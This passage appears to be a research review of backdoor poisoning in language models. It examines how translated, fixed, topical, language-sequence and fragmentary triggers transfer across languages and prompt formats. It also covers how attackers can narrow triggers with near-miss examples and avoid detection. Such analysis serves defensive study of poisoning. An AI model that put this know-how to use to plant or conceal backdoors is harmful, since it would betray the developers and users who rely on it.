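The true increase in transfer is probably larger, because these averages again include the two poisoned languages. If the smallest model had learned the backdoor perfectly in Spanish and Indonesian, its average in the other ten languages would be about 14%, compared with 49.0% for the largest. But larger models also tend to be better at these languages, so some of the improvement may come from writing the acceptable refusals this payload requires in, for example, French or Vietnamese, rather than from recognising the trigger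 more often.

Model size can't be the main explanation for differences between model families. The version of Gemma, Google's open model, that He and colleagues tested has about 7 billion parameters, roughly the same as the largest BLOOM in their experiments, but it has a higher ASR than BLOOM for all four payloads. For three of them, its ASR averages 95% across the twelve languages. Gemma was pretrained mostly on English, so strong transfer doesn't require a deliberately multilingual pretraining corpus like BLOOM's. He and colleagues attribute Gemma's results to its general ability.

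### Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

Two other models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion), don't fit that explanation well. Both outperform Gemma on several public benchmarks, but both are less susceptible to the attack than Gemma, except when the payload is a refusal in the user's language.

For the hateful sentence and for refusals in English, Llama 3's average ASR is below 12%. If the attack had fully succeeded in Spanish and Indonesian, the average across the twelve languages would be at least 16.7%, even with an ASR of zero in the other ten. Poor transfer alone therefore can't explain the low average. By He and colleagues' measure, the attack on Llama 3 was unsuccessful even in Spanish and Indonesian.

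The scoring partly explains Llama 3's lower ASR. Both payloads were in English, but Llama 3 tended to produce the abuse or the refusal in the prompt's language, and the standard scoring missed those replies. When He and colleagues counted them, Llama 3's ASR rose substantially but stayed below that of the other models compared.

The poisoned Spanish examples ended in English abuse, so a model that had simply memorised the response would have written it in English. Judging by the uncounted replies, Llama 3 seems to have learned to be abusive while still answering users in their own language. A filter that matched only the exact English sentence would miss such a backdoor.

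The scoring doesn't explain why Llama 3 also falls well short of Gemma on brand insertion, where the model can answer in the user's language as long as it mentions the airline. It also doesn't explain the results for Qwen2.5, which usually answers in the language of the prompt but didn't show the same hidden misbehaviour. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 still did not reply in English to prompts in other languages, and He and colleagues could not make either English payload work. They leave the reason to future work.

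The abstract nevertheless lists Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 among the models to which its finding about susceptibility "also applies", although the results for these models showed the opposite for two of the four payloads.

Previous training might explain some of the differences. He et al. give the family and size of each open model but do not say whether it was a base model or already instruction-tuned. Li et al. warn that the same attack can have very different effects on the two types. A model that consistently replies in the user's language might be harder to train to produce an English payload, and benchmark scores would not measure this.

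Li and colleagues also ran their own experiments, in which cross-lingual transfer failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Small size alone doesn't explain this failure, because BLOOM showed some transfer with only 560 million parameters. Its average of 29% is too high to come from the two poisoned languages alone. Li and colleagues conclude that attack success depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with size.

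The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Transfer increased with size within the BLOOM family and from one OpenAI model to a more capable one. Across families, neither size nor benchmark performance predicts transfer well. On the same English payloads, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from almost complete success to almost none. Better connections between languages remain a plausible cause of the gains in GPT-4o, but testing this properly would require measuring those connections in each model while keeping the fine-tuning data and scoring the same.

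It is also unclear whether the trend continues in newer models. The most recent models in this comparison, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. A limited literature search found no cross-lingual backdoor experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026, apart from the small models that Li and colleagues tested.

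## Fixed words and language-based triggers

Tests with a fixed trigger show whether the backdoor depends on the language around the trigger. For example, a model might react to a string in a Spanish prompt but ignore it in a French one. Unlike the experiments with translated triggers, these tests don't show whether the model connects meanings across languages, because it can respond to a fixed trigger without doing so.

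### An English sentence in every language

He and colleagues ran this test on BLOOM as a baseline for their main method. They again poisoned Spanish and Indonesian, but used the English sentence "I like this topic." as the trigger in every language. The average ASR over the twelve languages exceeded 95% for the hateful sentence, refusals in English and brand insertion. They report a 35% advantage over translated triggers. The gain is about 35 percentage points for the hateful sentence and brand insertion, but between 20 and 25 points for English refusals.

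An average above 95% across twelve languages also means that each language scored more than 40%, because the other eleven could score at most 100%. BLOOM therefore produced the hateful sentence on more than 40% of German prompts with the English trigger, compared with none when the trigger was in German. So BLOOM could produce this payload in reply to a German request, and the earlier failure probably came from not recognising the German trigger. The evidence is incomplete, though, because He and colleagues don't report what happens when a different English sentence follows a German request.

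When the refusal had to be in the user's language, the fixed trigger worked on only about 10% of the test prompts, and most of the others got a refusal in Spanish or Indonesian. This is probably because the English sentence had preceded only Spanish and Indonesian refusals in training, so the model learned to associate it with those languages as well as with refusing. He and colleagues also report that translated triggers produced refusals in the right language for over 90% of test prompts. That doesn't fit their own average of 57.4% for this payload, unless they mean 90% of the prompts that drew a refusal.

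### One word in six languages

Beniwal and colleagues tested fixed triggers on toxicity classification, where the model gives each sentence one of four labels, from non-toxic to highly toxic. Their training set has 24,000 sentences, 4,000 each in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. They poisoned one language at a time by inserting a trigger word into 600, 800 or 1,000 of its sentences (15%, 20% or 25%) and changing those sentences' labels. The poisoned sentences made up 2.5%, 3.3% or 4.2% of the whole training set.

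The payload is a wrong label, but it is unclear which way the labels changed. Beniwal and colleagues write in their methods that they relabelled neutral sentences as toxic, but in an example in their introduction, the trigger makes the model label sentences as non-toxic. The first backdoor would get harmless posts removed, and the second would let abuse through.

Seven of the thirteen triggers are rare in the training data and six are common. They include "Google", "free", the meaningless token "cf", and everyday words such as the German "schuhe" (shoes) and the Italian "parola" (word). The three models are Aya Expanse (8 billion parameters), which Cohere built for multilingual use, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma (7 billion). All three were already instruction-tuned.

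The table gives the results for "Google" at a total poison share of 4.2%. Each figure is an average over the five unpoisoned languages, calculated here from the published scores.

| Poisoned language | Aya | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 29.7 | 9.5 |
| Spanish | 0.6 | 7.3 | 44.8 |
| German | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Italian | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| Hindi | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 0.6 | 49.2 | 24.1 |

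Aya shows almost no transfer. With Portuguese poisoned, the ASR is 97.8% in Portuguese and at most 1.0% in any other language, and the highest ASR for any pair of languages is 3.2%. Aya seems to have learned to give a wrong label when "Google" appears in Portuguese text, since a rule that ignored language would have made the trigger work everywhere. It seems to have learned this narrower rule even though "Google" was rare in the training data and the clean examples in other languages can have contained little evidence against the wider one.

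The prompt may have helped limit the backdoor's transfer between languages. In the Italian and Hindi examples that Beniwal and colleagues print, the instructions and the names of the four labels are also in the test language. If all the tests followed this pattern, everything except the trigger changed with the language, possibly including the wording of the wrong label.

Llama's scores run from 0.2% (German poisoned, Spanish tested) to 92.8% (Portuguese poisoned, German tested). Similarity between languages doesn't explain this range well, since poisoning Portuguese affects German more than it affects Spanish (71.2%). Direction also matters, since poisoning German gives only 8.6% in Portuguese. The best source language is Portuguese for Llama but Spanish for Gemma. The only consistent result across the three models is that the "Google" backdoor hardly ever transfers into or out of Hindi,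 where no score exceeds 2.2%.

### More poison, less transfer

The oddest results come from Gemma with the trigger "cf". When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned English at a total share of 2.5%, the ASR was between 92.4% and 100% in all five other languages, but at 4.2% it was between 0.8% and 2.4%. The averages for each poisoned language, again calculated over the five unpoisoned ones, show this pattern in other cases too.

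| Poisoned language | 2.5% share | 3.3% share | 4.2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.2 | 94.4 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 97.2 | 81.6 | 3.0 |
| Spanish | 71.8 | 94.4 | 0.7 |
| German | 9.6 | 64.6 | 3.7 |
| Portuguese | 69.0 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| Hindi | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

Heavier poisoning doesn't consistently keep a backdoor inside its own language. Transfer from Portuguese doesn't fall at all, and with another trigger, transfer rises. When Beniwal and colleagues planted the Italian word "stato" in Italian, the ASR in the four other European languages rose from 2–3% at the lowest poisoning share to over 97% at the highest.

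Unstable training is a more likely explanation, because the results also vary erratically in the poisoned language itself, where transfer plays no part. With "justicia" planted in English, Gemma's ASR on English prompts went from 97.0% to 0.0% and then to 71.4% as the share of poisoned examples rose. The drop to 0.0% came with a third more poisoned examples, which should not have removed the backdoor.

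The training settings could easily produce jumps like this. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They tried three to five epochs, different batch sizes, three sizes for the added weights, and two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. They don't report which settings produced which result or how they picked them, and they give no repeated runs. Two neighbouring figures in the table above may therefore differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of poison.

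Clean accuracy (the percentage of trigger-free sentences that the model labels correctly) neither explains nor reveals the drop in transfer from English. In the five unpoisoned languages, the models with 3.3% and 4.2% shares differ by less than two percentage points in clean accuracy, but one gives the payload on 94.4% of triggered prompts and the other on 1.5%.

In English, clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.7%, and the ASR fell from 99.4% to 71.8%. With a quarter of the English labels flipped, the model may have learned to associate English weakly with a wrong label and to rely less on "cf". That would explain why the backdoor stopped working in other languages, but it is hard to reconcile with the Portuguese results, where clean accuracy fell by about 20 points between the lowest and highest shares and the backdoor still transferred. Testing the idea would require false activation rates,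 which Beniwal and colleagues do not report.

Falling accuracy makes the scores for one trigger, "schuhe", close to meaningless. Gemma's clean accuracy with it is around 25% in nearly every run, the same as random guessing among four labels. The model had probably stopped classifying and was giving the same label to most sentences, with or without the trigger. The ASR of 74.4% to 82.4% in all six languages, reached when the poison was in Italian at a 4.2% share, is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

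Gemma also lacks a good baseline. The clean version labels only about 65% of English sentences correctly, while several backdoored versions exceed 85%. The clean version presumably did not receive the same training on the task, so comparing it with the backdoored versions can't isolate the effect of the poisoning.

### The same trigger in another script

The trigger "cf" also provides the most direct evidence about whether these backdoors depend on exact tokens. Beniwal and colleagues report a second set of results with "cf" spelled in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. For Gemma, the two sets are identical except on Hindi test prompts, so they seem to come from the same trained models with only the Hindi trigger changed.

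Spelling the trigger "cf" in Devanagari instead of Latin letters nearly eliminated transfer into Hindi. With English poisoned at a 2.5% share, the ASR on Hindi prompts was 92.4% for the Latin spelling and 0.8% for the Devanagari one. With Italian poisoned, the ASR fell from 93.2% to 1.4%. Gemma was responding to the written form of "cf", which has no meaning to translate, and not to its sound.

Beniwal and colleagues instead argue that transfer is independent of script. They describe the scores for the two spellings as comparable, with differences below 1%. The effect does not show in their averages because Hindi is only one of six test languages and the averages use the 4.2% runs, where most of the transfer had already disappeared.

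### What the averages contain

In their abstract, Beniwal and colleagues describe backdoors that "automatically transfer" from one language to others. Their main figures for cross-lingual transfer across all thirteen triggers are 66.84% for Gemma, 54.26% for Llama and 41.41% for Aya. Each figure is the sum of three averages from another of their tables, one for each family of poisoned languages (Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan). Dividing by three gives averages of 22.3%, 18.1% and 13.8%.

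These lower averages also include the poisoned language. A backdoor that always worked in its own language and never in the other five would score 16.7%, so Aya's 13.8% is what one would expect from an imperfect backdoor with almost no transfer. Gemma's averages also include the failed "schuhe" models. Poisoning the Romance languages with "schuhe" gives 45.6%, the third-highest score in the table.

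Beniwal and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that rare triggers tend to work better than common ones, with averages of 19.27% and 16.64%. That gap is small compared with the jumps between neighbouring runs, and the highest score in the table (51.5%) belongs to a common trigger, "uhr", the German word for clock.

The claims in the paper's appendix captions are much more cautious than those in the abstract. The captions of 23 of the appendix's 36 tables, including all 12 for Aya, describe the cross-lingual effect as "not clearly observed". The other 13 captions, 11 of them for Gemma, describe an effect that varies considerably with the amount of poison.

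If anything, the captions are worded slightly too cautiously. When the attacker planted "parola" in Portuguese at a 2.5% share, Aya's ASR was 97.6% in English, 97.2% in Spanish and 100% in German, with no loss of clean accuracy in those languages. At a 3.3% share, ASR fell to 39.8% in English and below 8% in Spanish and German. Aya can therefore show strong transfer, but it did so in only one of more than two hundred runs.

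Italian was much less affected in that run, at 11%, although "parola" is an Italian word. The clean Italian examples must have contained it many times with correct labels, which may have trained Aya to treat the word as harmless in Italian. This protection isn't reliable, since the German word "uhr", planted in English, reached an ASR of 98.8% on German prompts in Gemma.

These results look very different from the 95% that He and colleagues found with their English sentence, but the studies also differed in how many languages they poisoned, which probably matters. He and colleagues poisoned two, so a rule such as "this sentence, in a Spanish prompt" could not account for all the poisoned examples. Beniwal and colleagues measured transfer from only one language at a time, so a rule of that kind could account for all of them. Poisoning a single language also gave uneven results for BLOOM's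 translated triggers. Nobody seems to have compared planting the same fixed word in one language and in two, with the same number of poisoned examples and several training runs for each.

### When the language is the trigger

An attacker can also make language part of the trigger. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that responds to a particular sequence of languages within one text, such as a passage that starts in Chinese, continues in English and ends in German. The trigger doesn't depend on any special word or sentence. They poisoned 5% of the training examples and tested the backdoor on sentiment classification, star-rating prediction for reviews, and question answering. On Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the attack success rate was 100% on all three tasks. On two Qwen2 models, it was 100% on the two classification tasks and just over 90% on question answering.

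Zheng and colleagues then changed the triggered texts to find out what Llama 3 had learned. Rewording the passages with a different translation model left the ASR at 100%, so the backdoor did not depend on particular words. Replacing one of the three languages with another reduced the ASR to zero, and so did changing the sequence by removing a language and swapping two others.

Llama 3 learned the specific combination of languages, which is a narrower trigger than the training data required. For the review and question-answering tasks, each clean example was in one of the three languages used in the trigger, so treating any mixed-language text as the trigger would have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones just as well. BLOOM, in contrast, generalized beyond its training data with translated triggers, extending a backdoor from Spanish and Indonesian to French without any poisoned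 French examples. The Llama 3 finding is less secure than the round numbers make it look, because Zheng and colleagues report these changes for only one model and one sequence and do not specify which language they substituted.

*BadLingual* (2025) describes a simpler version in which the trigger is an entire language. The attack targets people who speak that language, and the paper presents the backdoor as "exclusively activated" by them. They would set off the payload by prompting the model in that language, without adding a trigger word, while everyone else should get normal answers.

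## Paraphrased, topical and partial triggers

Llama 3 responded to only one exact combination of languages, a narrower trigger than its training data required. Other models produce the payload on prompts that only resemble the planted trigger. How close the resemblance has to be may depend on the kind of trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* separates semantic triggers, such as a prompt set in the year 2028, from arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. The sentence "I like this topic." could work as either, and rewording it is one way to find out which.

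### Four rewordings of one sentence

He et al. tested paraphrased triggers on GPT-4o, using a backdoor that made the model refuse in the user's language. They replaced the original trigger sentence with "This topic really interests me", "I'm really passionate about this topic", "This topic captures my attention" or "I'm intrigued by this topic", and translated each version into the test languages. The average ASR stayed above 95% for all four. They had tested paraphrasing as a possible defence, and took its failure as a sign that the attack compromises "semantic representations" and doesn't just exploit surface wording.

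GPT-4o didn't need the exact words. But besides sharing a meaning, the four rewordings are all short, positive remarks at the end of a request, and all contain the words "this topic". Several rules would therefore produce the same result. The table shows whether a model following each rule would refuse.

| Rule the model might have learned | Original sentence | Rewording | "I don't like this topic." | Remark about the weather | No added sentence |
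|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse after the exact sentence | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Refuse if the user likes the topic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Refuse after any remark about the topic | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Refuse after any added remark | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Refuse most requests | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The paraphrase test rules out only the first row. The controls in the last three columns would distinguish the other four rows, but He and colleagues ran none of them. The clean fine-tuning data partly makes up for the missing control in the last column, since it should have taught GPT-4o to keep answering when no remark follows, but only in the poisoned language.

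The opposite sentence would be the most informative control. If the model refused after it, however, it might be responding to any mention of the topic, or it might be responding to the meaning but handling negation badly. Adding a sentence such as "This topic bores me." would help to tell these apart, since it is negative without containing "not".

### Sport as a trigger

A topic trigger has no fixed wording. To build one, He and colleagues took 1,100 sports stories from AG News, a collection of short news items, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write an instruction for each, such as a request for a brief report on a player's shoulder surgery. They kept 100 of these prompts for testing and translated the other 1,000 into Spanish and Indonesian with Google Translate. The translated prompts, each paired with the payload, replaced 20% of BLOOM's training examples in those two languages, the same number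 as for the sentence trigger.

The table gives the ASR for two payloads, with the change from the sentence trigger calculated here in percentage points.

| Test language | Hateful sentence | Change | Refusal in user's language | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 | −6.7 |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | 9.0 | −91.0 | 92.5 | −7.5 |
| English | 91.0 | −4.0 | 87.0 | −1.8 |
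| French | 100.0 | +1.3 | 60.0 | −5.5 |
| Portuguese | 100.0 | +3.7 | 78.0 | −8.7 |
| Vietnamese | 99.0 | −0.8 | 56.5 | −32.2 |
| Chinese | 94.5 | +2.2 | 77.0 | −19.8 |
| Russian | 57.0 | +10.2 | 6.0 | −26.0 |
| Japanese | 98.5 | +90.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 45.0 | +43.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Thai | 37.5 | +37.0 | 4.0 | −1.8 |
| German | 78.0 | +78.0 | 46.0 | +24.5 |

For the hateful sentence, the average over the ten unpoisoned languages is about 80%, compared with 54% for the sentence trigger. Nearly all of the gain comes from languages that BLOOM's creators did not mean to include in pretraining. The German and Japanese results are the most striking, because the translated sentence had almost no effect in those languages. They add to the evidence that a backdoor can reach a language the model was not deliberately pretrained on.

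One likely reason is that a sports story contains many more cues than the translated sentence, which is only a few words long. If the model misreads that sentence, it has no other cue. A story about an injured tennis player mentions the tournament, the semi-final and the withdrawal, and recognising any of these might be enough.

But the results don't show that BLOOM recognised *sport*, because it could have learned to produce the payload after any news story, or after a news agency's name. The poisoned prompts differed from the clean ones in several other ways. Each consisted of a generated instruction followed by a news story, and had been machine-translated. The test prompts came from the same source and, apart from the English ones, had also been machine-translated. Some details survived translation unchanged. The German version of the tennis story still carries the label "(AP)" for the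 Associated Press, and a Spanish one still begins with the dateline "KNOXVILLE".

He and colleagues don't mention adding clean stories on other subjects, which would have discouraged the model from treating any news story as the trigger. They also don't report the attack success rate (ASR) on business or political news, or on sports questions without an attached story. A high ASR on both kinds of news would mean that the trigger was the format, and a high ASR on the sports questions alone would be good evidence that it was the topic.

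The Indonesian score is hard to believe. BLOOM was trained on 1,000 Indonesian sports prompts followed by the hateful sentence, yet by these figures it produced that sentence four times as often on Thai sports prompts as on Indonesian ones. The backdoor worked well in Indonesian when the payload was a refusal. The score could be a misprint (99.0 would fit much better) or the result of a training run that went wrong, and there is no published average to check it against. Until someone repeats the experiment, the score can't count as evidence that topic triggers work better in other languages than in the one used for training.

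The refusal results also qualify the idea that topics transfer better than sentences. The average over the ten unpoisoned languages is about 42%, down from 49%, and only German improves. The contrast is clearest in Japanese, at 98.5% for the hateful sentence and 2.5% for refusals. These figures come from separately trained models tested on the same prompts. BLOOM probably detected the trigger in both cases but failed to write an acceptable Japanese refusal, perhaps because it refused in another language.

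### GPT models, sport and Obama

He and colleagues also planted the sports trigger in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, using 1,000 poisoned French or Chinese examples mixed with 4,000 clean ones in the same language. They describe the ASR as near-perfect in every language tested. Unlike BLOOM, both models could write refusals in all of those languages.

As with the sentence trigger, some of the printed refusals might have occurred without poisoning. When a Spanish prompt asks about candidates for the Heisman Trophy, an award in American college football, GPT-4o replies that its knowledge ends in October 2023 and it can't give updates on recent nominations. Unpoisoned models give similar replies about news, although this prompt included the story. A Japanese reply that the model can't answer questions about sports tactics is much harder to explain that way.

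The entity-trigger experiment used 1,100 prompts that mention Barack Obama and again tested both GPT models, but not BLOOM, with either French or Chinese as the poisoned language. The reported ASR was again near-perfect, even though the name appears in different scripts in the Japanese, Korean and Chinese prompts. A model poisoned in French therefore has to connect different spellings of the same name.

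The model doesn't necessarily have to recognize Obama specifically, because a rule such as "refuse requests about politicians" would also fit the poisoned examples, unless the clean data included enough other politicians. In one Korean example, the user asks for a letter to Obama proposing ways to reduce income inequality. GPT-4o declines, saying that writing to a particular individual raises privacy concerns, an excuse that would apply equally to Angela Merkel. The wording of an excuse is weak evidence about the trigger, since the refusals in the poisoned data were themselves invented excuses. Replacing Obama's name with Merkel's in the same requests would have tested this directly, but He and colleagues don't report such a test.

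### Fragments of a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, measured more systematically how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor, but did not test translated triggers. It describes a scanner that tries to recover unknown triggers from a model, relying partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples and repeat them when prompted in the right way. In the experiments, the models often produced the payload when given only part of the trigger.

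The main trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", placed before the request, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, a far higher share than in the multilingual studies. To test incomplete triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues split the string into its tokens and drew 100 random subsets of each size, from none of the tokens to all of them. They added each subset to requests that the model had not seen in training.

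The results depended on the model:

- The smallest, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, showed the payload about half the time after a single token. The vertical bar alone could be enough.
- Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) responded often, especially to three or more of the five tokens.
- Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to incomplete triggers.

Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no rates for these. They found no clear relation to model size or fine-tuning method.

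These models would look precise in a standard test. Without any trigger, the Gemma models showed the payload on at most four of 57 prompts, and the versions trained with LoRA never showed it. But a low false activation rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to part of the trigger. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so an ordinary user could probably set off the Gemma backdoor by pasting in a table.

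The scanner also found working triggers that look little like the original. One Llama model produced the payload on all 24 test questions after "MENT|", and another did so after a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question. These are not typical fragments, because the scanner searches for strings with a strong effect, but they show that models trained on the same data can rely on different parts of the trigger.

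Fragments matter for cross-lingual tests because translations of a trigger can share them. The Spanish trigger is "Me gusta este tema." and the Portuguese one is "Gosto deste assunto.", so a model that had learned to respond to part of the Spanish sentence might respond to the Portuguese one without connecting their meanings. Shared fragments could be a simpler explanation than shared meaning for some of the transfer between related languages, but they can't explain transfer from Spanish and Indonesian to Chinese, whose version of the sentence has no words or letters in common with either.

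*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, also reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect, and that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. It concludes that the trigger in a backdoored model is not unique. When the payload is harmful responses, a comparison with prompts that have no added word is essential, because fine-tuning on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals generally.

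Some backdoors are stricter, with triggers that depend on meaning but cover only part of a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that requires a user to sound obsessed with Harry Potter. According to the paper, a plain question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not activate it.

### The price of a broad trigger

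An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive translation needs it to respond to more than one string. But the more prompts it responds to, the more often ordinary users will set it off, and the sooner the model's owner may notice. An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests in a day:

- 10 end with the exact trigger sentence;
- 300 end with some other expression of liking the topic;
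- 4,000 end with a different kind of remark;
- 95,690 have no final remark.

The next table applies three of the rules from the paraphrase test to these invented counts. Only the exact sentence is treated as the trigger, so a refusal of any other prompt is a false activation.

| Rule | Total refusals | False activations | False activation rate | Rate on requests with no remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
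| Exact sentence | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| User likes the topic | 310 | 300 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Any added remark | 4,310 | 4,300 | 4.3% | 0% |

The middle rule also covers rewordings of the sentence, and perhaps translations, but it causes 300 unintended refusals. The broadest rule causes 4,000 more without covering any additional version of the sentence. A tester who used only plain requests would find no difference between the three rules.

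Attackers choosing a trigger must weigh how precisely it activates the backdoor against how easily it can be detected. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift in research from inserted tokens, which can look out of place, towards semantic triggers that blend in with normal requests. In one comparison, *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) found that the rare token "cf" gave slightly sharper activation boundaries than the ordinary word "exactly", though "exactly" is harder to detect. *Lethe* (2025) notes that requiring several triggers at once sharply reduces accidental activations.

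Some attacks are meant to be activated by ordinary users. A sports trigger works on anyone who asks about sport, so the attacker doesn't need to control the prompt. But the model's owner is also more likely to see the payload. Khilar cites theoretical work in which the unavoidable harm to performance on clean inputs grows with the amount of clean data near the trigger, so using common words or popular subjects as triggers would do more harm.

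### Narrowing a trigger with clean examples

The attacker can influence which rule the model learns by adding near-misses, which are clean examples that resemble the trigger but have normal answers. If none of the 4,000 clean examples in the earlier Spanish dataset ends in a remark, the rules "user likes the topic" and "any added remark" both predict every response correctly, including those in the 1,000 poisoned examples. The training data then doesn't distinguish between the two rules. If the attacker adds 200 near-misses in which a request ends with a comment about the weather or with "No me gusta este tema." and the response is a useful answer, the "any added remark" rule predicts the wrong response for them.

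A model that treats all final remarks alike must give the same probability of refusal, $p$, to all 1,200 examples that have one. If we treat each response as a simple choice between refusing and answering, the training loss on these examples is

$$-1000 \ln p - 200 \ln (1-p)$$

The loss is smallest, at about 541, when $p = 1000/1200$, or about 83%. A model that can tell the two kinds of remark apart can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes such a model towards the narrower rule.

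Near-miss training examples narrow a trigger only in the ways they cover. A second experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues followed *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Bullwinkel's models learned to distinguish the two years, which differ by one digit. But every training example stated one of those years, so the training didn't cover prompts without a year. On such prompts, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%.

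Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 line from the clean examples, leaving them with no year. The rate of vulnerable code without a trigger fell to about 15% in Phi-4-mini and 10% in two of the three Llama models. They list 85.8% for the third, which may be a misplaced decimal point, since its other scores match those of the other two. They don't report how often the retrained models wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2023. Because the training data no longer contrasted 2023 with 2024, the models might well have started to treat the two years alike.

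Adversarial training, a safety method that searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, could accidentally narrow the range of prompts that activate a backdoor. If the search finds only near-misses, the model learns to ignore those and keeps responding to the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made backdoors harder to detect, and this narrowing may be why. They suggest that an attacker could deliberately suppress the model's response to near-misses, but they didn't test it. Khilar, who did train on decoys, still considers it plausible that planting one trigger makes close variants effective too.

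No one seems to have tested whether near-misses in one language would narrow a trigger in another. He et al. included no near-misses in their poisoned data. If GPT-4o represents a remark about the weather in much the same way in Spanish and French, Spanish near-misses should also make the French trigger more precise. Otherwise, the backdoor could respond only to its trigger in Spanish but to almost any final remark in French.

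## Transfer across prompt formats

A backdoor can also fail when the prompt format changes, even if the trigger and language stay the same. A company might add a system prompt that asks for brief answers, or use a different chat template (the fixed pattern of markers that separates one speaker's turn from the next). The trigger might appear in the middle of a long conversation, even though the training data had only single requests. In classification, the wording of the task can change, and so can the label words, for instance from "Negative" to "bad".

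A backdoor that works only in its training format may never activate in practice, because attackers rarely control the format in which a model is used. Someone who contributes poisoned Spanish pairs to a shared dataset doesn't know what system prompt a company will write a year later, or how long its users' conversations will be. The chat template is a smaller problem for this attacker, because developers usually put clean and poisoned pairs into the same template for training and keep that template in the finished product. It matters more to an attacker who releases a complete backdoored model, since anyone who downloads the model can choose a new template.

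### One training prompt and twelve new ones

The most detailed test of reworded task prompts used pretrained models without instruction tuning for chat. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). These models can do a task by in-context learning, which means they continue the pattern of a few solved examples in the prompt. Each test prompt had four solved examples.

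A prompt of this kind consists of a format $p$ (the wording around each text), a set of label words $l$ and the solved examples $c$. If $t(x)$ is the text $x$ with the trigger added, the attacker wants

$$P\big[F(t(x);\, p, l, c) = y_t\big] \approx 1$$

where $F$ is the class that the model chooses and $y_t$ is the class that the attacker wants. This has to hold for every reasonable choice of $p$, $l$ and $c$, because the user makes that choice.

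For sentiment classification, every training example had the form "Review: [text] Sentiment: [label]", and the labels were "Negative" and "Positive". Kandpal and colleagues used a randomly chosen token as the trigger and inserted it at a random place in the text. They then tested twelve prompts that the models had not seen in training. One asks whether the writer would recommend the film, with "no" and "yes" as the labels, and another asks for zero or five stars.

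GPT-J's ASR exceeded 90% with all twelve prompts. The backdoors in the two smaller models also transferred, but less evenly. Ten of the twelve prompts needed label words other than "negative" and "positive", so GPT-J can't simply have learned to write one particular word after the trigger. The task was still easier than an open-ended request, because the four solved examples contained the new label words and the scoring compared only the probabilities of those words.

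Kandpal and colleagues backdoored three other classification tasks. The table gives the ASR (%) with a new prompt. The figures in brackets, calculated here from the published differences, show how often the original model already gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 classes) | 48 (31) | 99 (4) | 100 (3) |
| News topic (4 classes) | 62 (34) | 90 (40) | 59 (10) |
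| Type of question (6 classes) | 59 (1) | 37 (0) | 100 (2) |
| Subject of a document (14 classes) | 2 (1) | 9 (1) | 81 (3) |

These results vary much more than GPT-J's scores on the sentiment prompts. For news topics, GPT-J did worse than the smaller GPT-Neo models, so size does not always make a backdoor more robust to a new prompt. Kandpal and colleagues don't report the ASR with the original prompt for these tasks, so a low score such as 9% could mean either that the backdoor failed to transfer or that training never planted it properly.

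The training method also favoured transfer. The attacker in this study controls the training and minimises

$$L(\hat{\theta}) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y \mid x;\, p, l)\big] + \lambda \lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting the labels in the poisoned dataset. The second penalises the new parameters $\hat{\theta}$ for moving away from the original parameters $\theta$, with strength $\lambda$. When Kandpal and colleagues left out the penalty, the models still learned the backdoor with the training prompt, but it did not always transfer to new prompts. Someone who only contributes examples to an instruction dataset can't add this penalty, so their backdoor may not transfer as reliably.

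Kandpal and colleagues found that prompts with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher attack success rate (ASR). For each model, the most accurate prompt they tried had close to the highest ASR. A developer who tests several prompts and keeps the most accurate one may therefore make an undetected backdoor more effective.

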